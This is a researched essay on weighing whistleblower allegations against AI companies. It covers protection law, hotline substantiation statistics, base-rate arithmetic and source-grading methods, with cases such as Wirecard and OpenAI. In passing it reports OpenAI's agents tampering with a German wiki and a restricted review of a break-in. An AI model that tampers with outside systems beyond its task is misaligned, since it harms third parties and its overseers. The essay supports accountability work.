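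An authority needs much more to punish the company. Under SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but would normally have to show that the violation more likely than not occurred. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court deciding whether to protect the engineer looks only at what she knew and whether someone in her position could sensibly have believed what she reported. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), England's Court of Appeal held that a lecturer who reported what he took to be a crime could be protected even if it was not one.

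The two thresholds differ because punishing an innocent company may do it lasting damage, while protecting an employee who is wrong obliges a company to keep or compensate one person. A ruling for a whistleblower is therefore not a finding that her allegation is true, and a journalist shouldn't report it as one.

### The tests in California, Europe, Washington and Britain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. They may report it to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with authority to investigate.

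The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Someone outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore have no protection under either law.

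The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires whistleblowers to have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the European Commission's warning that protection against retaliation would cover reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. That date has passed, but each country implements the Directive through its own legislation, so the details vary.

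The European Commission's AI Office had already opened a channel for such reports, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, for people with a professional connection to the companies that the office supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Members of the public have a separate form, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, and must give their names.

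Anonymous reports are more useful when they come through the inbox than in an unsigned letter, because an official can reply with questions. She can ask an unnamed engineer which system stored a test result, or who else attended a meeting, and check the answers.

The United States has no federal law written for AI insiders. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the remedies would be reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. BillTrack50 lists no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced, and in July 2026 AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, was still urging Congress to pass it. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great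 American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section against retaliation. Neither appears to have become law by December 2026.

The Senate bill uses the words "reasonably believes". AIWI likewise writes that whistleblowers would need a reasonable belief, but Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that they would only have to act in good faith. The difference matters because an employee who hates her boss and has a folder of genuine test results has a reasonable belief, but a hostile lawyer could argue that she lacks good faith.

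| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the person reporting needs | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | The employer or an authority; the public in limited circumstances |
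| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in committee | Reasonable belief that there is a violation or security vulnerability | Managers, federal officials, Congress |
| UK Employment Rights Act, as amended in 2013 | In force | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show wrongdoing and that reporting it is in the public interest | The employer or a regulator; others on stricter conditions |

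SB 53 does not list the press among the recipients of protected reports. Under the Directive, someone who goes public keeps her protection mainly if the authorities failed to act on her report, if she reasonably fears imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would be risky or pointless. A source may therefore break a contract or lose her legal protection by talking to a reporter, but neither would make her account less likely to be true.

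### Why motive seldom matters

Britain used to protect only reports made in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* in 2004, the Court of Appeal upheld a tribunal's decision to deny protection to an administrator who had accused her manager of fraud. The tribunal accepted that she believed the allegations but found that she had made them out of personal antagonism. Later that year Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into the murders committed by the doctor Harold Shipman, recommended dropping the good faith requirement.

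In 2013, the British Parliament dropped the requirement that whistleblowers act in good faith. A tribunal can now reduce a whistleblower's compensation by up to 25% if she acted in bad faith, but it can't refuse to protect her for that reason. The EU Directive's preamble states that motives should be irrelevant to protection, and SB 53 doesn't mention them.

There are good reasons for this. A faulty safety test endangers the public equally whether a loyal employee or a resentful one reports it. Many of the people who know most about wrongdoing are compromised because they took part in it or quarrelled with those who did. If protection depended on pure motives, employers would look for impure ones, and retaliation hearings would focus on the accuser's character.

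American securities law goes further by paying whistleblowers. Someone whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that the agency reduced but did not cancel four awards because the whistleblowers had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

Motive still matters in some legal cases. In Britain, a worker who takes a story to a newspaper generally loses protection if she did it for personal gain. These rules decide only whether an employer may punish someone, so a reader can still consider motive when an allegation rests on the accuser's word alone.

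### Penalties for lying

A person who knowingly makes a false report has no reasonable belief in it and so gets no protection. The Directive also requires EU countries to penalise people proved to have knowingly reported false information, and to allow their victims to claim compensation. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. SB 53 creates no special penalty for an employee who lies, but it forbids AI developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

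The word "knowingly" protects people who make honest mistakes. If engineers could be prosecuted for misreading a test log, sensible ones would keep quiet. An authority can also mistake a true report for a malicious one, as BaFin did with Wirecard.

The SEC barred five people from its whistleblower programme in fiscal 2025. It can bar someone for making three or more frivolous claims for awards, such as asking for a share of the fine in a case unrelated to their tip, so the figure does not measure how many people lied.

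### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the alleged policy breaches involved work with an outside evaluator, and that all three had recently posted about AI safety. After they published a letter of protest, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not describe what any of them had done.

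The three researchers described different events. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, the outside group that had examined the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Her account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with two other advocates.

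All three can testify to what their managers told them. Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests is an inference about its motive. OpenAI's silence about details is weak evidence against the company, because employers rarely discuss dismissals in public, whether or not they had good reasons. The messages to METR, the written policy and the dismissal letters would be much better evidence. So would a record of how OpenAI treated employees outside the safety teams who broke the same rules.

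Koch points out that OpenAI's president had just signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent evaluator. That makes the firings look bad, but a company can make that promise and still have rules about which documents staff may send.

SB 53 might not help the researchers much. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those who may receive a protected report, so a message to METR would be harder to defend than a complaint to a manager with power to investigate. If one of the three showed that a protected report contributed to the firing, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway. As of December 2026, no court or agency appears to have ruled on the dismissals. Even if the dismissals were lawful, they could discourage other staff from speaking frankly to evaluators, as the three said they feared.

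### What companies find when they investigate

The largest record of outcomes comes from internal hotlines. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44% of its reports, meaning that an investigation found them correct or partly correct.

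That figure is the rate at a typical organisation, but the rate ranged from 28% to 62% across the middle half of organisations. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, also found large differences between companies. Some workforces may send in better reports, and some investigators probably try harder.

| Kind of report | Substantiated in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
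| Data privacy and protection | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

These percentages pool the reports from all the organisations, so they aren't strictly comparable with the median of 44%. Reports about faulty products and mishandled data prove true relatively often, perhaps because an investigator can inspect the product or the access log. Reports of retaliation and discrimination depend on a manager's motive, which is harder to prove. In a retaliation case, the company is also judging its own treatment of someone who complained. The accounting figure fell from 61% to 46% in one year, so a single year's rate for any category isn't very reliable.

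At a typical organisation, investigators substantiated 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. Some of that gap may be because anonymous allegations are weaker, but investigators also can't easily ask follow-up questions of someone they can't identify. Only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. An anonymous report therefore deserves somewhat less initial belief than a signed one, but it is still well worth taking seriously.

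### Why an unsubstantiated report may be true

NAVEX defines an unsubstantiated report as one that proves "inaccurate as reported". It puts cases with insufficient information in a separate category and leaves them out of the substantiation rate. If a fifth of all reports fell into that category (an invented figure), an organisation with a substantiation rate of 44% would have confirmed 35% of all the reports it received.

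In practice, each company decides which cases go where. An investigator who interviews a manager, hears a denial and finds no emails may well close the case as unsubstantiated, although she has only failed to prove it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that investigators confirm 70% of true reports and mistakenly confirm 5% of false ones. If 60% of all reports are true, the share they substantiate is

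(0.7 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.44

This matches the median, even though well over half of the reports are true. The investigators missed 30% of the true reports, or 18 in every 100 received. They closed 56 in every 100 as unsubstantiated, so 32% of those (18 of 56) are true.

### Second-hand reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX. Personnel matters such as harassment made up 54.9% of the reports, and accounting only 0.7%. An average across all hotline reports therefore mostly reflects workplace complaints, and is little guide to how often someone is right that a company has falsified its safety record.

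Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. That would be surprising if most reports had been malicious. The correlation doesn't prove that hotlines prevent legal trouble, because a well-managed company may both encourage reports and avoid legal trouble.

A related study by the same two researchers, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. If they substantiated 40% of first-hand reports, for example, they would substantiate about 59% of second-hand ones.

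This finding is compatible with the arithmetic of Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman, in which each retelling weakened the evidence, because that arithmetic followed one claim from person to person, whereas the study compared different claims. People often report petty grievances of their own, such as a colleague moving their stapler, but seldom report somebody else's. The people who saw serious wrongdoing may also be too frightened or too involved to report it themselves. Second-hand reports are therefore more likely to be true to begin with, even though each becomes less reliable in the retelling.

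The finding gives only limited support to Sutskever's memo, because he was already considering Altman's removal and so had more reason than a typical hotline user to pass on a weak complaint.

### Who exposes fraud, and who gets paid

Hotline records leave out people who go outside the company. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposed frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against large domestic companies, and removed cases that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. Almost all the companies had settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have involved mistakes or negligence rather than fraud.

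In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. The short sellers' share is partly inferred from unusually large bets against a company's shares shortly before the news broke. Still, short sellers exposed nearly as many frauds as employees did, which is another reason BaFin should not have treated their involvement as a rebuttal of the allegations against Wirecard.

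These percentages measure the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed, not the share of employees' allegations that were true. The 17% would be the same even if employees had made ten false allegations for every true one, because the sample excludes false allegations.

The study does provide some evidence on whether rewards attract false accusations. People who expose fraud against the government can claim 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, and this matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The share of lawsuits that judges dismissed or companies settled cheaply was lower in health care, though it should have been higher if rewards attracted liars. An accuser's hope of a reward is therefore poor evidence that the accusation is false.

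The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and gave awards to 48 people, or about one for every 560 tips. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of those tips, and without their tips the ratio is about one award for every 310. Someone trying to discredit whistleblowers could present that second ratio as a success rate of 0.3%.

The number of awards doesn't measure how many tips are true. A tip earns an award only if it contains original information, leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million and comes from someone who then applies. A true tip about a small fraud, or one the agency already knew about, earns nothing. Cases also take years, so most of the 2025 awards went to people who had sent their tips earlier. One whistleblower helped the SEC identify witnesses and saved its staff considerable time, but received no payment because the agency had not collected anything.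 The SEC refused awards to 275 people that year, and the reasons it lists concern eligibility and usefulness, not dishonesty.

### How often retaliation claims succeed

Of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said their employers had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs. Yet people who complain of retaliation seldom win. Retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, go first to the US Labor Department. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) studied the outcomes from the law's first three years. The department's investigators decided in favour of 3.6% of employees, and its judges in favour of 6.5% of those who appealed.

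Many employees lost for reasons unrelated to whether their employer had retaliated, such as missing a 90-day deadline or working for a subsidiary that the law did not clearly cover. Moberly also thought that officials had misapplied the burden of proof. His figures are old, and the Supreme Court has since clarified in *Murray v UBS Securities* (2024) that employees need not prove that their employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the decision against them.

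These figures and NAVEX's 16% don't measure how often whistleblowers' original allegations are true. An employer can lawfully dismiss someone who was right about a fraud if it would have dismissed her anyway, and punishing someone for a report can be unlawful even if the report was wrong. If Korbak sued OpenAI and lost, the judgment might not settle whether his safety concerns were justified.

### Attacks for profit

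The best evidence about false accusations comes from the stock market. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous articles, published between 2010 and 2017, that attacked medium-sized and large companies. Share prices fell after the articles appeared and then rebounded sharply. Mitts also found suspicious trading in options, contracts that can pay off when a share price falls. He estimated the total mispricing at more than $20 billion.

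Traders who publish false alarms can escape the loss of trust by changing pseudonyms. Mitts compared writing styles and found that some authors abandoned a pseudonym once investors had stopped trusting it, then began again under a new one. They could build a reputation under one name, use it to profit from a falsehood, and then discard the name.

These results show that organised, dishonest attacks on companies are a real problem, but they don't measure how often allegations are false. Mitts measured an average pattern in prices, and a price can recover because the company convincingly denied something true. Wirecard's shares recovered after the pseudonymous Zatarra dossier of 2016 and reached a record high in 2018, when much of the company's profit was imaginary.

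Mitts's explanation also depends on writers being able to change names, which Coxon and Korbak can't do. If either turned out to have invented something, future employers and reporters would remember it. Mitts's study is therefore a good reason to distrust an anonymous account that attacks a listed company, but a much weaker reason to distrust a named former employee.

### Putting a real rate into the calculation

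The odds calculation needs a starting rate, and NAVEX's median of 44% is the closest we have to a real one. That equals odds of 0.44/0.56, or 0.79 to 1. The first example of this method used invented likelihood ratios of 10 for an authentic internal document and 0.75 for a hired publicist. With the same ratios, the document alone raises the odds to 7.9 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

| Starting rate | With a publicist only | With an authentic document only | With both |
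|---|---|---|---|
| 44%, NAVEX's median for all reports | 37% | 89% | 85% |
| 34%, NAVEX's median for anonymous reports | 28% | 84% | 79% |
| 16%, NAVEX's rate for retaliation | 13% | 66% | 59% |
| 0.3%, SEC awards per tip | 0.2% | 3% | 2% |

Whether the accuser has a publicist makes little difference in any row. The starting rate matters more. If the threshold for publication is 75%, the same document is enough for a reader who starts from 44% or 34%, but not for one who starts from 16%. All three NAVEX rates justify opening an inquiry at a threshold of 5%, even when the only other fact is that the accuser has a publicist.

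The bottom row shows the effect of wrongly using the SEC's award rate as the starting rate. A reader who did this would think an allegation with a genuine supporting document was 97% likely to be false. A starting rate has to be the share of similar allegations that are true.

NAVEX's median only partly meets that condition. It counts partly correct reports as substantiated, so it overstates the chance that every detail is right. It also leaves out true reports that investigators failed to confirm. Newspaper allegations also differ from hotline reports. An employee who risks her career to speak publicly has probably thought harder than someone who fills in a web form, and a careful editor will have rejected the weakest stories. But reporters prefer dramatic allegations, and *Rolling Stone* showed that a search for the most shocking case can find a false one. Nobody has measured which effect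 is larger, so it is better to try starting rates from perhaps 20% to 60% than to rely on 44%. With an authentic document, that range gives final probabilities of 71% to 94%.

### The missing record for AI insiders

No comparable record exists for reports against AI companies. The cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic became famous because they were dramatic or well documented, so counting how many proved true would not give a base rate. Neither California nor the EU's AI Office appears to have published the outcomes of the reports it has received.

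California will probably be the first to publish information on reports from AI employees. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports his office has reviewed. A total alone would be as easy to misuse as the SEC's count of 27,000 tips. To show how often reports prove true, the office would have to state how many it investigated, and how many of those it confirmed, disproved or could not resolve.

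## Standards of evidence for journalists, regulators and the public

Until California or the EU publishes outcomes, nobody can look up how often AI insiders turn out to be right. But anyone judging a new allegation can compare it with earlier allegations and look for what distinguished the true ones from the false ones.

| Case | Kind of claim | Best evidence | Signs of organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
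| OpenAI's exit agreements | What a document said | Signed papers and OpenAI's apology | Leaks to one reporter; lawyers for the SEC complaint | True; what Altman knew is disputed |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | An event, and what the company did about it | Edit history and OpenAI's admission | Exclusive report to Reuters | Event true; pressure on staff unproven |
| Sam Altman's honesty | Character | First-hand accounts by Murati, Sutskever and Toner | Witnesses in contact; a dossier linked to Musk | Unresolved |
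| Jacob Coxon's resignation | Colleagues' beliefs, conduct, a forecast | Colleagues who agreed by name | An exclusive; reportedly a PR firm | Beliefs partly confirmed; forecast open; campaign unproven |
| Fake accounts against Lynas and OpenAI | Pollution, stolen data, electricity bills | Matching posts and the operators' prompts | Fake accounts, probably run from China | Theft claim unsupported; claim about bills partly right |
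| Campaigns paid for by companies | Conduct of rivals and critics | Emails, website code, tracking links | Hidden clients, recruited writers | Campaigns real; some of their claims fair, others invented |
| Wirecard | Forged contracts, missing cash | A law firm's report, customers, banks | Short sellers, some of them anonymous | True |
| *The Washington Post* and *Rolling Stone* | A private event, on one woman's word | A false employer; a fraternity's records | Apparently Project Veritas at the *Post*; none at *Rolling Stone* | The *Post* rejected its story; *Rolling Stone* withdrew its own |

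For the covert campaigns, the third column gives the evidence that exposed them, because their claims often had little behind them.

### Signs that separated true from false

Records settled more of these disputes than anything else. Former employees had OpenAI's exit papers, and anyone could read the wiki's edit history. The accounts that complained of stolen ChatGPT data produced no records. Wirecard's bank confirmations were forged, so a record is most reliable when it comes from someone with no reason to fake it.

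Independent witnesses also made a difference. The *Financial Times* called businesses that had never spoken to Wirecard's critics, while everyone who supported Jackie's story in *Rolling Stone* had heard it from her.

Specific details helped only when somebody checked them. Jaime Phillips named her employer, and one phone call showed that she had lied. Nobody can disprove a general charge this way. For example, IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* quotes Mira Murati's taped testimony that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The memo about Altman contained a more specific version, which somebody could test by asking Jason Kwon.

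The accused party's answer was informative when it addressed the details of the accusation. OpenAI apologised for its exit papers and did not call them forged, and the fraternity in the *Rolling Stone* case gave checkable facts about the night and its members. Wirecard's executives talked about short sellers instead.

A company may have a fair reason for saying little, but readers can check that reason against its other statements. Before the wiki story appeared, OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Yet Seetharaman and Satter write that OpenAI, based on its own analysis of the material the day before publication, disputed one expert's description of the agents' tampering as attempted hacking. OpenAI had evidently seen enough of the material to respond on that point.

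### Signs that did not

Both accurate and false accounts have had help with publicity. The researchers who found the wiki posts arranged an exclusive, and their report was accurate. Phillips's story was false, and Project Veritas planned to publicise her conversation with the *Post*. Jackie had no publicist, but the central parts of her published account were discredited.

Timing was no better a guide, partly because people can interpret it in opposite ways. To explain why a familiar warning suddenly spread so far, Goertzel argues that Coxon chose his moment with the support of a practised network, while the newsletter Interconnects describes him as having stumbled into a "powder keg", "totally unaware of what was going to come". A message in which Coxon discussed the date with somebody would help to decide between these explanations, but the size of his audience does not.

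Many honest accusers have a grievance because companies often treat them badly, so a grievance doesn't show whether an accusation is true. Pav Gill left Wirecard under pressure, and his documents were genuine. Whether a rival or investor benefits doesn't show it either. Short sellers profited from Wirecard's collapse, and Facebook would have profited from a scandal at Google, but only the accusation against Wirecard exposed a fraud.

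These signs are still worth a reporter's time because they may lead to a hidden payer, but they cannot replace checking the allegation.

### What eight cases cannot measure

Three of the allegations in the table proved true on their main point: the exit agreements, the wiki incident and Wirecard. All three came with records. If only half of all true allegations came with records, three picked at random would still all have them one time in eight.

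These cases are not a random sample, either, and the comparison is circular. We know the three allegations were true because records settled them, so records were almost bound to look like a reliable sign of truth. A true allegation without records would probably still be in dispute, as the one about Altman's honesty is.

To measure how reliable a sign is, a researcher would need a large sample of allegations, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, and a way of establishing the truth that did not depend on the sign. Readers can use the table to decide what to look for, but not to calculate a likelihood ratio. An allegation that lacks the listed features may still be true.

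### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have long had to judge reports from people with mixed motives. British naval intelligence developed the *Admiralty system* during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer rates the source of each report with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
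| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are supposed to be independent, so a report from a known liar can be graded E1 if other sources confirm it. BaFin's officials could have given the short sellers an E and still graded their claims separately.

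Most whistleblowers would get an F, since they have never given information before. An F means the grader doesn't know whether the source is reliable, while an E means the source is unreliable. The grade also has to be for the person the information originally came from. BaFin received the story of Bloomberg's supposed extortion from a Munich prosecutor, whom most officials would grade A or B. But he was passing on what a lawyer said Jan Marsalek had said, so the grade should have been Marsalek's.

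Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, give an example of this kind of evaluation failing. An informant code-named Curveball presented himself as an insider, saying he had worked as a chemical engineer in support of Iraq's biological weapons programme. That kind of access would have made him worth hearing, but he had invented the story, and his claims were a significant part of the evidence that led to the 2003 invasion.

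People find it hard to grade a source separately from its information. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that graders mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3, which suggests that they based both grades on their opinion of the source. People who read the grades have trouble too. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given a graded report about each, and separately to assign a probability to every grade. In about a third of cases, the choices did not clearly agree with the probabilities.

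These experiments tested whether people use the grades consistently, but didn't test whether grades improve their judgment. The case for the system therefore rests mostly on common sense. Writing down two grades at least forces an editor to notice when she has assessed only the source. She should add a sentence explaining each grade, because a colleague may interpret "C3" differently.

### Comparing explanations

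CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed the *analysis of competing hypotheses* to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and every piece of evidence down the side. She marks how consistent each piece is with each explanation, adds up the inconsistencies, and prefers the explanation with the fewest.

Listing the possible explanations across the top of a grid is valuable in disputes about whistleblowers. The three parties that dissented from the German inquiry into Wirecard considered only two, a giant fraud or a conspiracy of critics. A grid with four columns would also have included a true allegation with organised publicity and a false allegation that nobody organised.

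The scoring is harder to defend because it counts only the evidence against each theory. Suppose four strong documents support an allegation and one witness firmly contradicts it. A rival theory with no supporting evidence and one mild inconsistency would still score better.

Karvetski and Mandel tested the method on 227 Canadian graduates. Participants first gave the probabilities they attached to phrases such as "likely" and to Admiralty grades such as A1 and F3. They then used a background check and two graded informants to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist in six invented cases. Karvetski and Mandel randomly assigned some participants to use the method, and compared each participant's answers with what probability theory implied from that person's own readings of the evidence.

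The method gave no advantage on any of several tests. Both groups assigned the two explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100%, gave different answers to cases with the same structure, and changed their estimates too little in response to the evidence. People using the method also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither side. The participants were not professional analysts, and the experiment measured the consistency of their judgements rather than their accuracy. But Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which intelligence analysts who used the method were less consistent than a control group and marginally less accurate. The one benefit to those analysts was a better sense of which evidence was useful.

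Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier finding that users of the method tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the duplication easier to see. Someone investigating a campaign who gave each of twenty scripted posts its own row could count one accusation twenty times.

A reporter or official should therefore keep Heuer's list of explanations but drop his score. She should first merge all the rows of evidence that come from the same person. Then, for each row, she can estimate how often such evidence would turn up under each explanation, which is what a likelihood ratio requires.

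### A standard for each action

The percentages below come from putting invented costs into the cost formula, A / (A + D). Readers who disagree with these costs can substitute their own, which would change the percentages but probably not their order.

| Who | Action | What to require | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Report that someone made the claim | Proof of who the accuser is and what access they had; a chance for the company to answer each detail | 33% |
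| Journalist | Report the claim as fact | An authenticated record, or independent witnesses with direct knowledge; a serious attempt to disprove it | 75% |
| Journalist | Report that a campaign exists | The same, for who organised it and what they hid | 75% |
| Regulator | Order the company to keep its records | A specific claim that could be true | 1% |
| Regulator | Open an inquiry | A believable account of how the accuser could know | 5% |
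| Regulator | Compel documents | Confirmed access, and a list of records that could settle the matter | 20% |
| Regulator | Impose a sanction | Proof that meets the legal test, after the company has replied | 90% |
| Reader | Suspend judgement | Nothing | None |
| Reader | Share the claim as true | What a journalist would need to report it as fact | 75% |
| Reader | Change their mind | Evidence likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse | None |

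Attributing a false claim to its source does less harm than stating it as fact, but many readers will remember only the accusation. Reporters should therefore state near the top of the story what they could not confirm. When a claim has already reached a hundred million people, as Coxon's did, leaving it out of the paper protects nobody, and a story that separates the confirmed parts from the rest may help.

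A regulator should first order the company to keep its records, because evidence can be lost during a delay, as Jackie's phone records were. An innocent company would have to do little more than store them. If the regulator announces an investigation of the accusers, as BaFin did, it should also announce that it is examining the company.

Most readers have nothing to decide, so they can wait. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident the day after Reuters reported it, and conceded the main point about its exit agreements within a week. But waiting doesn't always help. Wirecard held out for almost 17 months after the first articles based on Gill's documents. In the meantime, a reader can raise her confidence in a claim, say from 40% to 60%, without telling anyone that it is true.

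### The same proof for a charge of coordination

Anyone who claims that an accuser is the front for a campaign should meet the standard of evidence they would demand from her. They should produce records or independent witnesses, give details specific enough for her to answer, and show that they tried to disprove their own claim.

The charge that an insider's warning is a coordinated attack has three parts, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them. Somebody must have organised the publicity, hidden their part in it or disregarded the truth, and had enough influence over the accuser to use her as a front. Pirate Wires' summary of its report on Coxon, which SmokingJoe copied, offered some evidence for the first two parts and none for the third.

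A journalist who has confirmed only that a PR firm booked the interviews can report that, but not that a campaign exists. Until someone proves that it does, the company's claim of a campaign is an allegation, to be attributed like any other. The accuser should get the same chance to respond to it that the company had to respond to the accuser's claims.

### An altered test result

In this invented example, Anna tested models for dangerous abilities at an AI company until March. She says that a new model gave useful help with making a biological weapon in 31 of 200 trials, and that somebody changed the figure to 3 in the published safety report. The company had passed her over for promotion. She has hired a publicist, and she speaks out a week before a vote on an AI bill. A competitor's chief executive reposts her within the hour. The company replies that an activist network is behind her.

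The next table starts from 20% and 60%, the ends of a reasonable range for allegations of this kind.

| What the reporter learns | Likelihood ratio | Belief from 20% | Belief from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicist, grievance, timing and rival, taken together | 0.7 | 15% | 51% |
| An authentic screenshot shows 31 of 200 | 5 | 47% | 84% |
| An engineer she found herself says nobody repeated the test | 3 | 72% | 94% |
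| **Either** the company still talks only about Anna's backers | 2 | 84% | 97% |
| **Or** it produces the log of an honest second test, which matches its cloud provider's bills | 0.02 | 5% | 24% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and both follow from the row with the engineer.

On the first day, a regulator should order the company to keep its test logs, the drafts of the report and the messages between the people who wrote it. It should open an inquiry even at 15%. A newspaper might reasonably hold the story. If Anna has already posted it, the newspaper might instead report it as her claim, after confirming that she had the job and access to the results.

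The screenshot is weaker evidence than it looks. It proves that the model once scored 31, but an honest company might have found a fault in the test, fixed it and got 3. The engineer's account helps because it addresses that possibility. A colleague who only remembered seeing the 31 would add almost nothing, because the screenshot already proves that score.

With the engineer's account, a reader who began at 60% has enough evidence to call the alteration a fact, while one who began at 20% falls just short. An editor whose decision depends on her starting estimate should look for another record. The company's cloud provider billed it for computing time, so the invoices may show whether a second test took place, much as a bank could show whether Wirecard had its money.

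The newspaper should also be careful about using the word "falsified", which implies that somebody misreported the figure on purpose. If nobody repeated the test, the company published a figure that its test did not produce, but an employee could have copied the wrong line by mistake. A message asking for a lower number would be evidence of intent, and a regulator considering a fine would want to find one.

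The company's own allegation is poorly supported so far. There is a publicist, but that doesn't show that an activist network is involved. If the reporter then obtains an invoice showing that a group lobbying for the bill paid the publicist, readers should know that and trust Anna's unsupported statements somewhat less. If the group also wrote her posts before she resigned and hid its part, the newspaper could report a covert campaign, but the model's score in the screenshot would still be 31.

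### The companies hold most of the evidence

Unlike Anna, most insiders won't have a screenshot, because the logs and messages belong to the company and taking them may break the law or a contract. This is the strongest objection to these standards. Requiring records favours whoever owns them, so the accused company can wait and truthfully say that nobody has proved anything.

The review of the Hugging Face break-in shows that a company can let outsiders in and still limit what they see. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, but Nolan reports that it set the terms. They could examine roughly the week around the breach and had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that period. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after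 somebody had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised the deeper problem that such groups need the company's goodwill to get access again.

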